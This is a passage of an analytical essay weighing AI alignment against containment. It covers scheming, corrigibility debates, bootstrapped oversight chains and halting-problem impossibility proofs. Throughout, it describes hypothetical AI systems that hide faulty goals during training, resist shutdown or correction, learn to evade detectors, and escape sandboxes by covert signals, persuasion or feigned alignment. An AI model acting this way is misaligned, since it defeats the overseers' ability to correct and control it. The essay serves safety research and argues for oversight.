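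Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That is far too confident, because weakening one argument for expecting schemers makes us more uncertain about how common they will be, not nearly certain that there won't be any. Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a goal separate from its habits of behaviour, and say that training has to produce only systems that behave well "in all scenarios they are likely to encounter", but the parity argument is about scenarios outside that range. One reader responded by pointing to birth rates, which have fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and about 1.0 in China, in conditions unlike those in which humans evolved.

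*Counting arguments in AI safety* takes a more moderate view, which seems right. Counting gives some evidence, but less the further the count is from how people train AIs. In the comments, its author points out that most possible DNA for a creature cleverer than a mouse would probably produce one without legs, yet evolution easily produces legs. We don't know how hard it is to set up training that produces harmlessness as reliably. One reader still thought friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of counting, but agreed that nearly all the work is finding out how training changes the odds.

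A video-game experiment by Langosco and colleagues, raised in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, may be more informative than any count of the rules an AI could learn. An AI learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went right. Training had given it the wrong goal, and nobody could have told this from its training scores. But the researchers fixed this by moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games. Countless strange rules would also have fitted these games, but the AI learned to go for the coin.

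The fix took little effort because the researchers knew what to vary. Another commenter made a similar point about the claim that networks naturally learn what humans want. When a network learns the wrong thing, developers look at its mistakes, guess what was missing from the data, add it and try again. The networks people end up using are the ones for which this worked. This is reassuring about flaws that developers notice in time to fix, but the parity argument is about flaws they don't notice until it is too late.

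There is also some evidence that training current models for one good behaviour brings others with it. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this may make weak AIs more useful than they had expected. But they doubt that the models have learned real goodness. The models might have learned to give too much weight to social consensus, for example, and too little to uncomfortable truths. A superintelligence that pursued this flawed version of goodness with full force could do great harm, although one that overvalued consensus sounds less frightening than one with a random goal.

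### Letting each generation check the next

Clymer mainly objects to the premise about situations the makers never considered. He agrees that nobody can predict what an AI will do once it is vastly more powerful than it was in training, but he thinks nobody has to. In his view, people need only build an AI they can trust with fairly ordinary research, and that AI can help build and check a slightly more capable one. Each new AI does the same for its successor, so no generation has to align a system much smarter than itself.

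In Clymer's example, people first train AIs on machine-learning projects that would take a human expert 12 months, and check that the AIs follow instructions. They then ask these AIs to build a system that people can trust with 24-month projects. Clymer suggests two ways that weaker AIs could check a stronger one. Many of them could work together to grade it, or they could ask it questions they already have the answers to, such as forecasts about events that have since happened. They would also have plenty of time to do this, since ten thousand copies of a good researcher working at ten times human speed would do 25,000 years' worth of research in three months.

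He also thinks the starting point is achievable. Models trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages, so following instructions seems to carry over to new situations fairly well. His argument doesn't require the first AIs to be safe with unlimited power, a standard he thinks most humans would fail. He had a kind and ethical friend at college who said he would, given the option, kill everyone and replace them with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. The early AIs only have to follow instructions on projects much like the ones they trained on.

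Readers criticized several parts of the plan. One asked what happens if alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step. Its chance of surviving ten steps is about 82%, and its chance of surviving 34 is about 50%. If each step doubles the length of the projects, ten steps would take the AIs from one-year projects to thousand-year ones. But this calculation assumes that alignment is either intact or permanently lost. Clymer expects partly aligned AIs to build better-aligned successors, in which case later generations would repair some earlier mistakes. Mistakes could also get worse if each generation passed on a flaw it couldn't see in itself.

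The same reader doubted that solving one alignment problem helps much with the next. For example, a way to stop a model from making up facts doesn't do much to stop it from flattering people. Engineers keep fixing security holes in software, but programs never become free of them because new features introduce more. If alignment is like this, each more capable generation of AI will bring new flaws about as fast as earlier generations find fixes for the old ones.

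The first generation is the most serious difficulty because the whole chain depends on it, and an AI that isn't yet dangerous may not be aligned. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too smart to trust. Clymer replies that a system that can do one-year research projects would be enough, and he sees no reason to be confident that it would scheme. Another commenter thought that a year of original research requires general reasoning, and an AI capable of it could also reason about why it was doing the work and what it might do instead.

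People would also find it hard to check an AI's alignment research. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because the people grading it couldn't tell the difference. The AI might similarly produce a plan that looks convincing but wouldn't work. Its overseers would have to judge whether a change made the next AI more obedient or just better at avoiding oversight.

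However small the steps in the chain are, at some point an AI will have a real chance of taking over for the first time. Clymer answers that to take over, the AI would have to disobey instructions on a project similar to the ones in its training, so if it has learned to obey on those, it should obey here too. That is reasonable for an AI that obeys out of habit, but it doesn't help with one that, like the robot that wanted to go to B, has been obeying only until it could safely stop.

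Clymer's proposal makes the parity argument less worrying if the first generation is trustworthy. It replaces one large jump into the unknown with many small ones, each checked by an AI almost as capable as the one it is checking. But people could also use these trustworthy AIs to search a box for ways out and to guard a slightly smarter successor inside it. Carlsmith thought human overseers would need this kind of help to restrict a superintelligence at all. So if the proposal works, it weakens the escape argument too.

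## Whether alignment differs because the system is not an opponent

Clymer's chain of AIs can start only if the first generation isn't working against the people who train it. Bailey thought this separates alignment from containment, because only containment requires people to outwit the AI. The case for this distinction rests on three claims. First, containment has to hold against an AI that is searching for ways out, while an aligned AI never starts that search. Second, people who know what an AI wants can predict the outcome it will reach without predicting the steps it will take. Third, greater intelligence makes an AI harder to contain, but it helps an aligned AI find and fix its own faults.

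### A search that nobody starts

Alignment Forum's *Non-Adversarial Principle* explains Yudkowsky's design rule by describing an AI as searching for a strategy that serves its goal. If the AI wants to reach the internet and its keepers have removed the cable, they are hoping that its search will find no other route. They then have to worry about strategies they never imagined. For example, they might not have thought that the AI could produce phone signals by using its memory in a certain rhythm. The alternative is to build an AI that wouldn't try to do anything on the internet even if it had access. If that works, it no longer matters whether the keepers have missed a route.

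The rule allows containment as a backup. A nuclear power station has a concrete shell in case the core melts down, but its designers don't let the core melt down and rely on the shell to contain it. Designers of an AI should likewise make it safe even if it suddenly got internet access, while still keeping it offline. If it did try to escape, they should be astonished and find out which of their assumptions had failed.

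Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes two ways to avoid a hostile search. Under direction, the AI has the right goals, so its makers don't mind if its searches succeed. Under limitation, the AI doesn't think or act in areas where its makers haven't finished aligning it. Opposition, which includes boxing, means stopping an AI that would do harm if it could.

Direction requires a lot of an AI with an off switch. The AI has to want the switch to exist and to reflect what its operators decide. It must not want to influence whether they press it, or to cause anything afterwards except an orderly shutdown. Under limitation, the AI would never think about the switch. Arbital would still include a big red lever to cut off the computing centre's electricity, but only as a fallback.

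Designers may be relying on an AI's weakness without realising it. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* asks them to imagine that the AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome. If it would then do something terrible, they should treat this as a bug, however unlikely the AI is to become so powerful. Suppose NASA found that a rocket's software would crash and make its engines explode if four planets lined up. Even if the planets weren't due to line up for a hundred years, the engineers would fix the fault, because they would conclude that the program was handling some more general case wrongly.

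An AI that is safe only because it is boxed fails this test, but an AI can pass without having perfect values. Programmers who plan to watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button are assuming that no gain will be too fast for them to react. An AI that passed the test would pause by itself whenever it gained an ability that nobody had approved. It would have to recognise new abilities reliably, but it wouldn't have to know how to use unlimited power well.

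Nobody can carry out the omnipotence test, because it is a thought experiment about a design. Designers who are wrong about their AI's goals will also be wrong about whether it passes. The test therefore gives them something to aim for, but it doesn't resolve Falkovich's worry about misalignment that nobody has thought of.

### Christiano's exchange with Yudkowsky

In the comments on Arbital's page, Christiano asked whether the test requires a system with many parts, or a world with many AIs, to stay safe if one part becomes omniscient and the others don't. He thought this would be nice to have but seemed ambitious. He also doubted that it mattered much, because he didn't expect one AI to get far ahead without the AIs that design new AIs noticing. He wasn't persuaded by the objection that we shouldn't trust the real gap to be small if a large enough gap would cause a disaster, since designers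 can say fairly precisely how small the gap has to be.

Yudkowsky replied that a system shouldn't become unsafe when one part gets much smarter than another. He said its designers should make it detect the gap and then either limit the smarter part or shut down. He asked what would keep Christiano's system safe if a large gap appeared. Another reader pointed out that Christiano had only called this situation unlikely and hadn't claimed the system would be safe in it.

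The disagreement matters because many plans for alignment, including Clymer's, use AIs to check other AIs. If the AI under inspection might have bad goals, these plans work only while the checkers can keep up with it. In Arbital's terms that is opposition, though people call it alignment. Yudkowsky's detector has a similar weakness, because it must detect the gap before the smarter part learns to hide it.

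Christiano's bet may still be reasonable, since keeping several AIs at roughly the same level is less ambitious than foreseeing everything a superintelligence could do. But people who make this bet can't also reject containment just because it relies on guesses about what an AI can't do.

### Harm without hostile intent

Even if nobody gives an AI a hostile goal, it can find the mistakes in its instructions just by searching for the plan with the highest score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its makers score plans correctly except for one in 10,000, which is disastrous but gets the top score. If the AI picks the highest-scoring of ten plans, it has about a 0.1% chance of picking a disastrous one. The chance is about 63% with 10,000 plans and over 99.99% with 100,000. A wider search makes the AI more likely to find a mistake even when it isn't looking for one, just as it makes the AI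 more likely to find a way out of a box.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons in *AGI Ruin* to expect such mistakes when people grade an AI's work. Graders make predictable errors, and an AI that predicts their grades accurately will learn those errors too. It can also get high grades by deceiving the graders or taking control of the grading. If developers punish the bad thoughts that a detector finds, they partly improve the AI's thoughts and partly make its bad thoughts harder to detect.

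An AI searching for ways to do what people want can also search for things they don't want. For example, a clever enough AI trying to fetch coffee will look for ways to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off first. Alignment Forum warns that this reasoning tends to reappear elsewhere when a designer blocks it in one place, and calls putting the non-adversarial principle into practice a major open problem.

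The two approaches differ less than the principle implies. A hostile AI in a box looks for exits from the start, while an AI with a slightly wrong goal does harm only if it searches widely enough to find a plan where the error matters. Its makers can narrow the search, but that makes the AI less useful, just as a tighter box does.

### Predicting the result from the goal

As with Deep Blue, you can sometimes foresee a result without foreseeing the moves if you know what the agent is trying to do. Carlsmith writes in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that he is quite confident his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, even though Bob has never had one. He doesn't have to imagine every opportunity Bob might get. Knowing the goal helps the keepers of a hostile AI much less, because they can foresee the danger without knowing how to prevent it.

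Carlsmith also explains how people might come to trust an AI in a situation they can't test. Suppose they train an AI not to press a button that gives it extra computing power, which would help with almost any task, but they can never observe it with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They could leave fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of its training too, then test what it does when it first meets each group. If it doesn't press the button in any of these tests, it probably won't when it first meets a Dolphins fan.

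Carlsmith accepts that a real opportunity to take over the world may differ in important ways from the situations used to test an AI. But the AI's makers don't have to predict its behaviour in every possible situation. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, even strange motives can be good enough if they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets.

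People often worry that an AI's goals won't survive its transformation into something vastly more intelligent. Carlsmith replies that if the AI would have to escape before it could transform itself, its makers need only ensure that the original, weaker AI refuses to escape. He argues by analogy that it is easier to judge whether you can trust a kind person with your money than how that person would behave after taking a drug that made them more intelligent. When developers do want to make an AI smarter, he recommends doing so while it still has no dangerous options, and testing it again before giving it any.

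All of this depends on the AI not misleading the people who study it. Carlsmith considers this the hardest part of the problem, and points out that very few sciences study a subject that is trying to make the scientists wrong.

### Becoming an opponent during training

Developers don't start with an AI that already has the right goal. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* describes the likely history of the first really dangerous AI. It would learn to predict text, then to answer questions, and then to act in the world, mostly by writing code and doing office work. If it came out of one stage with goals that were only partly right, it would have a reason to hide the faulty part during the next, like the robot that secretly wanted to go to B. So the makers may face an opponent before they reach the agreement that Bailey described.

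Even a small fault in alignment could make an AI its overseer's adversary, although the two agree about nearly everything. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) gives the example of an AI that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values. If the AI's values differ even slightly from the overseer's, it may serve its own better by preventing the overseer from changing them.

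Developers can try to avoid this conflict by aligning an AI before it is clever enough to deceive them. Carlsmith suggests studying the ingredients of deception separately, so that no single AI has all of them, or deliberately building a deceptive AI to learn how to catch others. Developers could also give the AI fewer reasons to oppose them. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that some unintended preferences, such as certain kinds of desire for reward, would take few resources to satisfy, and that refusing to satisfy them would needlessly turn a cooperative AI into an adversary. Satisfying such preferences wouldn't help with an AI that wanted control over the whole future.

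How developers use a detector also matters. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of all training runs produce a deceptive AI, and a detector catches 90% of these without ever flagging an honest one. If the developers discard every AI that fails and start again, the one they keep has about a 9% chance of being deceptive. If they instead train a failing AI until it passes, they may only teach it to hide better, and the chance could stay near 50%. Carlsmith thinks both methods can favour well-hidden deception, but that training against the detector is much more likely to do so.

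Alignment may therefore require people to outwit an AI after all. Its advantage over containment is that people can try this while the AI is no smarter than they are, whereas keepers who want to use a contained superintelligence have to guard the superintelligence itself.

### Whether a nearly aligned system would repair itself

More intelligence could help an aligned AI's makers because the AI would want to remove faults that kept it from doing its job. According to Arbital, a sufficiently advanced AI would probably fix ordinary software faults in itself, such as memory leaks. A less advanced AI might not, and an early fault could cause changes that the AI later preserves. A wrong goal is harder to repair because the AI has no reason to consider it wrong.

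Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* that people can aim for an AI that helps them check whether they built the right AI, correct its mistakes and stay in control, so they don't have to give it exactly the right values. Most agents prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so an AI with a distorted version of what people want would pass on the distortions. A corrigible AI, in Christiano's sense, wants its successors to share its overseer's preferences. It may understand those preferences only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would like it to understand them better.

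Many slightly different starting points would then lead to the same place, which Christiano calls a "broad basin of attraction". He pictures a succession of AIs walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small mistakes lead back to the path, rather than along the balance beam people often imagine, where any slip is fatal. If he is right, the makers don't need to foresee every flaw, because a nearly corrigible AI would help them find the ones they missed.

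He also thinks this starting point is fairly easy to reach. Nobody needs a detailed theory of human values to predict that people want a robot to turn off when they press the off button. Judging whether a plan would mislead someone should also be easier than inventing the deception. A smarter AI should be better at both.

Yudkowsky objects in *AGI Ruin* that corrigibility conflicts with most goals, since most goals give an AI reasons to resist shutdown. He compares making an AI corrigible to training a machine that has learned arithmetic to answer 555 for 222 + 222. The machine might learn to give that answer, but the rest of what it has learned about addition gives 444, so the exception would probably fail on problems unlike those in its training. He adds that MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown.

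Christiano's corrigible AI would have the goal of doing what its overseer currently wants, so it would turn off when the overseer wanted it to, without needing an exception for the off switch. This is a good reply if training produces that goal. But an AI that had some other goal and had only learned to be obliging would look the same for a while. Christiano accepts that corrigibility learned through training could fail in unfamiliar situations, and that some small changes to an AI could still push it away from corrigibility.

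A commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives an example of a mistake that an AI wouldn't fix. If people try to give an AI the goal of human flourishing but define it slightly wrong, the AI might pursue "human schmourishing" instead. It would get better at working out what schmourishing requires, and would resist attempts to change its goal to flourishing. So an AI can improve its understanding of the goal it was given and still leave its makers' mistake in place.

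Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) argues that even a willing AI couldn't help enough. Gillen imagines building a new kind of cargo ship and testing it only on a lake. The builders would soon fix the leaks and bad handling, but they also have to promise that the ship will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear, which no lake test shows. They would have to work out how much stress the waves could cause and test whether each part could bear it.

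For an AI, the equivalent of the storm might come after it has helped with ten large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Researchers don't understand training well enough to predict how these experiences will change it. They can train away each fault they see, but this may only teach the AI to pass their tests. The AI would also be guessing how it will change, so its help wouldn't give researchers the theory they lack.

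Gillen concludes that this route is almost certain to fail, but the argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Gillen reached the estimate by imagining faults that would pass every test and judging how likely each one is, and admits that deliberately looking for such faults could exaggerate the danger. The argument does show that wanting to repair a flaw doesn't guarantee being able to see it, and Christiano's ravine requires both.

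A fault can also damage the means of repairing faults. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay by Yudkowsky, describes how NASA lost Viking 1, a Mars lander that could receive new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to help with its ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction. A bad round of training could likewise overwrite an AI's willingness to be corrected.

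Some researchers want to rely less on the AI to notice its own faults. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* suggests that even if nobody can solve alignment, developers could learn to catch and fix misalignment. This would help with an AI that lets them fix it, but they would need to catch one that resists correction before it could stop them.

### How the chances change with time

Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks suggests another possible difference. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from remaining in some condition, so it adds up over time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. Containing an AI looks like a state risk because the containment has to hold every day, while aligning it looks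 like a step risk because its goals may stay right once people get them right.

If a box has a 0.1% chance of failing each day, its chance of lasting a year is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. With a 1% daily chance of failure, that falls to 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6%. Suppose people have a 70% chance of aligning an AI. If its goals never change, the chance that it is aligned is still 70% after one year or ten. But if its makers retrain it every month, with a 1% chance of spoiling its goals each time, the chance falls to 0.7 × 0.99¹², or about 62%, after a year. The table extends these invented examples to ten years and adds two in which people can make repairs.

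| Situation | Chance of being safe after one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Box with a 0.1% daily chance of failure | 69% | 2.6% |
| Box with a 1% daily chance of failure | 2.6% | Almost zero |
| Box with a 1% daily chance of failure that halves every 30 days | 55% | 55% |
| AI with a 70% chance of being aligned and stable goals | 70% | 70% |
| The same AI with a 1% chance of going wrong at each monthly retraining | 62% | 21% |
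| The same AI and the same drift, but each retraining also has a 9% chance of repairing bad goals | 84% | 90% |

The last row is a simple model of what Christiano hopes for. The AI's chance of being aligned moves towards 90% wherever it starts, because at that level repairs balance new faults. But the model counts an AI as safe if it went wrong and people later repaired it, so it assumes that the AI did nothing irreversible before the repair. If the AI resisted repair, the figures would return to those in the row above.

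Boxes don't have to decay either. If keepers find and close exits quickly enough, the total risk stays limited, as in the row where the daily risk halves. The daily risk may also be misleading, because the keepers' uncertainty may be about whether the box has an exit at all, and the AI would find one on its first day or never. In that case, their chance of success is fixed at the start, as it is when aligning an AI with stable goals.

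Repeated exposure to new risks makes the chance fall. For a box, these could be software updates, new staff or a smarter AI. For alignment, they could be retraining, unfamiliar situations or the AI's own reflection on its goals. Over a long period, alignment has an advantage only if the AI's goals are more likely to stay stable than the box is to stay secure, or if the AI helps to keep its goals stable. Christiano expects a corrigible AI to manage gradual drift in its values, unless the drift is large enough to destroy its corrigibility.

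### The first critical attempt

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle. In *AGI Ruin* he imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turned out to work. He thinks people with that textbook could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without it, they would normally learn from their mistakes, but a serious enough mistake with a dangerous AI would leave nobody to learn from it, so they have to succeed on what he calls the "first critical try". He doesn't demand perfection, and says he would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

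It is therefore unfair to compare alignment after a century of retries with a box that has to work the first time. A textbook written after that century might cover boxes too. Yudkowsky has a separate reason to expect less progress on boxes, which is that the people guarding them aren't secure systems. A superintelligence might influence them in ways they couldn't understand even if they watched it happen. A century of practice might teach people about these weaknesses, but it wouldn't necessarily remove them. Alignment and containment may therefore still differ in principle, but that doesn't show that alignment is more likely to succeed at the first critical attempt.

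Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* points out that having only one chance isn't always worrying. If you drink deadly poison from a bottle of water, you won't learn from the mistake, but bottled water is very unlikely to be poisoned. People have also done difficult things on the first attempt, such as landing on the Moon, by learning enough from safer trials. So the danger depends on how likely failure is and how much people can learn beforehand.

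Carlsmith places the first critical try at the point when an AI first becomes able to take over if it chooses to. From then on, people depend on its motives. He thinks people might prevent any single AI from reaching that point by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it. Preventing a group of AIs from becoming able to take over together would be harder, because people would probably need some AIs to restrain others. AIs might also overwhelm people without coordinating, if many of them seized power around the same time, for example during a war.

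On this definition, a box that works postpones the first critical try for alignment, because the AI inside can't take over, whatever its goals are. But the box's own critical try comes when it first holds an AI that could take over if it got out. The people running the box can test it first by having human experts and weaker AIs try to break out, just as alignment researchers can study weaker AIs. But neither group can practise on a superintelligence without taking the risk it is trying to avoid.

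Alignment and containment could also fail at the same time. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes a company that aligns an AI almost powerful enough to be dangerous, then builds a superintelligence using the same methods. The methods fail for reasons that a little tinkering would fix, but the new AI passes the tests that caught the old one's faults. The company puts it in a sandbox, and it gets out by finding a weakness, persuading someone, or pretending to be aligned until people release it. The essay compares this to Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's steam vehicle of 1769, which had no brakes and reportedly hit a wall. Earlier steam engines had pumped water, so they hadn't needed brakes.

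One commenter replied that developers will train many smaller AIs before a superintelligence. New problems could appear at any step, but that doesn't make a catastrophic one likely at every step. Christiano takes a similar position in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can still learn something about it from earlier experiments and failures.

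Yudkowsky answers in *Irretrievability* that learning a lot may still not be enough. NASA had experience with earlier space probes and understood the relevant physics when it launched Mars Observer in 1992. Eleven months later, NASA lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapours had leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage without gravity. Yudkowsky adds that lending someone ten dollars can't show whether to trust them with a billion, because a thief can wait for the larger sum.

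These examples show that careful people can fail, but not how often they do. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for discussing accidents in reactors and spacecraft while ignoring the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that came home. A reader of *Irretrievability* thought the real disagreement was about how much of what people learn from weaker AIs will still apply to stronger ones. That seems right, though neither side has measured how much will carry over.

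More critical attempts will also follow the first, because each new AI will have greater abilities. Carlsmith argues that an early success would give people some evidence that their methods work, and an AI they could use to prepare for the next attempt. People who had contained an AI would also gain some evidence that their methods work, but that AI might still want to get out, so they would have to check everything it told them about containing the next one.

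## What the impossibility proofs show about each approach

A mathematical proof would be a better reason to trust a box or an AI's goals than a run of early successes. Falkovich doubted even proof, because he could imagine a vastly smarter AI ignoring a proof about either one. Several computer scientists have tried to prove that no such guarantee is possible. Most of their proofs build on a 1936 result about ordinary computer programs.

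### The halting problem

Some programs stop, or halt, and others run forever, and it is often hard to tell which a program will do. Suppose a program checks every even number above 2 in turn and halts if it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false. Anyone who could tell whether this program halts would therefore know whether the conjecture is true.

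The mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. Suppose someone had written a checker that could do this. You could then write a program called Contrary, which reads the code of any program and runs the checker to predict whether that program would halt when given its own code. If the prediction is yes, Contrary runs forever, and if it is no, Contrary halts. When Contrary is given its own code, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong about at least one program.

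Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no procedure always finishes and gives the right answer in every case. People can still answer an undecidable question in many cases. For example, whether a program halts is undecidable in general, but a program that counts to ten and stops obviously halts.

### The proof about containment

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, picture a superintelligence as a program that takes in the state of the world and acts on it. To contain it, in their sense, people must stop it from acting whenever it would harm humans and let it act otherwise. That requires a checker, which they call Harm, that can tell whether any given program will harm humans. Their proof that Harm can't exist has five steps:

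1. Suppose that Harm exists and always gives the right answer.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, harms humans.
3. T runs in isolation, so running it hurts nobody. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T halts, and does none if T runs forever.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether T halts on I.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

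The step from programs in general to superintelligence relies on the assumption that a superintelligence could run any program that a computer with unlimited memory could run. If so, deciding whether it will do harm is at least as hard as deciding this for all those programs.

The proof shows less than the title suggests. Containment here means preventing an AI's harmful actions while allowing its harmless ones, so an AI in a sealed bunker isn't contained, even though it does no harm. The proof therefore doesn't show that a boxed AI would get out. The first version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), examined whether a perfectly reliable set of control strategies could guarantee containment. The published version assumes that people have already contained the AI perfectly and are testing it, and examines whether they could verify that it was safe to release. That is close to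 asking whether they could verify its alignment.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people act without such guarantees in daily life. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't eventually lead to nuclear war, yet people sensibly open apps. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They also allow that an approximate checker might work, with an error rate that people could make very small but never zero.

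### The same proof for alignment

Rice's theorem (1953) extends Turing's result to almost anything a program might do. It covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it ever prints the letter X. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it is longer than a page, which is easy to check.

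Melo, Máximo and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to alignment in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025, first posted in 2024). They assume that people have already specified what they want by writing a program that checks whether any output is acceptable for a given input. An AI is aligned if its output passes this check for every input. Some programs would meet this standard and others would not, so by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it is aligned.

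They also describe an AI that would fool any supposed alignment checker. The AI contains a copy of the checker, runs that copy on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. They compare the AI to an author who reads a library catalogue's prediction of whether the author's book will have a sequel, and then does the opposite.

| Step | Containment (Alfonseca and colleagues) | Alignment (Melo and colleagues) |
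|---|---|---|
| Suppose a checker can always tell | Whether a program will harm humans | Whether a program behaves acceptably |
| For any program T and input I, build | A program that runs T on I, then harms humans | A program that runs T on I, then behaves acceptably |
| What the new program does | Harms humans exactly when T halts | Behaves acceptably exactly when T halts |
| What follows | The checker would solve the halting problem | The checker would solve the halting problem |

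The two proofs use the same argument and differ only in the property they apply it to. The parity argument is therefore right that anyone who rejects containment because of the first proof should also reject alignment because of the second. But neither proof depends on the program being intelligent. The same reasoning shows that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program adds up a column of figures correctly, yet accountants still rely on spreadsheets to do this. The proofs therefore add little to the escape argument, which depends on the AI being better than its keepers at finding ways out.

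### What a proof about every program leaves open

Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program. The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from settling the question for a particular program. A checker can also avoid the theorem by sometimes returning "unknown". If people run only the programs it approves, they will reject some safe ones but won't run a dangerous one.

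Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard particular cases can be with busy beavers, which are very simple programs that write as many symbols as any program of their size can before halting. When they published, nobody was sure which program with five internal states was the busy beaver, because about 40 other programs seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved it, which confirmed the record-holder, a program that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The general problem is still undecidable, but people solved the five-state case with methods that suited those programs. The six-state case looks far harder, since one six-state program halts only after more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

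Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that proofs about particular programs will help with superintelligence. They say such proofs work only for very restricted programs, such as train schedulers, while a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language and take the whole state of the world as its input. The point about languages is weak, because programmers prove things about particular programs written in general-purpose languages. The point about the world is stronger, because proving that a program won't hurt anyone requires an accurate model of what its actions would cause. Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal by Dalrymple and others, would combine such a model with a precise safety rule and a program that checks the AI against both. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, replies that the guarantee is only as good as the model and the rule.

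Fox also doubts that Rice's theorem applies to containment. A program could write a secret in its memory, erase it and then give a harmless answer. Anyone watching the memory would learn the secret, even though the program's outputs match those of one that leaks nothing. Containment would then depend on how a program computes, but Rice's theorem covers only outputs. The HaltHarm proof doesn't need Rice's theorem, but it does assume that running T is harmless in itself, which this kind of leak calls into question. Fox still suspects that containment is undecidable, partly because of Yudkowsky's role-plays. But the role-plays tested persuasion, so they are no evidence about what a procedure can decide.

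Real computers also have limited memory, so strictly speaking the halting problem is decidable for them. A machine with *M* bits of memory has only 2*ᴹ* states, and if it returns to an earlier state without new input, it will repeat itself forever. But Melo and colleagues point out that checking a computer this way takes a much larger computer, which would take a still larger one to check.

### Building a system that people can check

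Melo and colleagues conclude that people should build AIs whose alignment follows from their design, instead of trying to check arbitrary AIs. Builders would start with a few components already proved to have the right property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way would also have the property, and people could build an unlimited number of them.

Their simplest example is an AI that is guaranteed to halt. Each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with finitely many layers always halts. In principle, people could give it every possible input and have the judge assess every output. But even inputs of 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 letters, would require about 10³⁰¹ checks.

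They therefore suggest running the judge while the AI is in use and replacing any output it rejects with a standard acceptable reply. Every output of the combined system is then certain to pass the judge, however bad the network inside it is.

Agents make this harder. A language model always finishes a single reply, because developers cut it off at a maximum length. An agent calls the model repeatedly until it marks the task complete, which may never happen, and a judge that assesses each reply separately may miss their combined effect. Melo and colleagues propose limiting the number of calls, or designing the AI so that it always ends in one of a few final states. They suggest about 32 states, so that specialists could study each one.

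Another proposal is to give the AI a penalty that grows with time. To use invented numbers, suppose the AI can never earn a reward above 100 and running for *t* minutes incurs a penalty of *e*^(*t*/10). After about 46 minutes, the penalty exceeds any possible reward. But this stops the AI only if its goal is to maximize reward minus penalty, and training may have given it a different goal. A counter that cuts the AI off works regardless of its goal.

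Guaranteed halting makes it possible to check an AI's alignment, but as Melo and colleagues say, it doesn't make the AI aligned. They assumed that the judge exists. Someone still has to write it, and it has to be fast enough to use. Großmann cites work by Ball and colleagues that identifies settings in which filtering a model's outputs for harm would take impractically long.

The judge is a form of containment, since it restricts what leaves the system and doesn't rely on the network's goals. Containment can therefore avoid the impossibility proofs in the same way as alignment, and Moon and Varshney have already done this by proving that PocketFlow never carries out a forbidden action. A box is easier to prove things about than a large neural network because its designers can keep it small and choose a simple rule, such as no emails to outsiders. But a box that had to prevent every kind of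 harm would need a judge as good as the one alignment needs.

### What the newer proofs add

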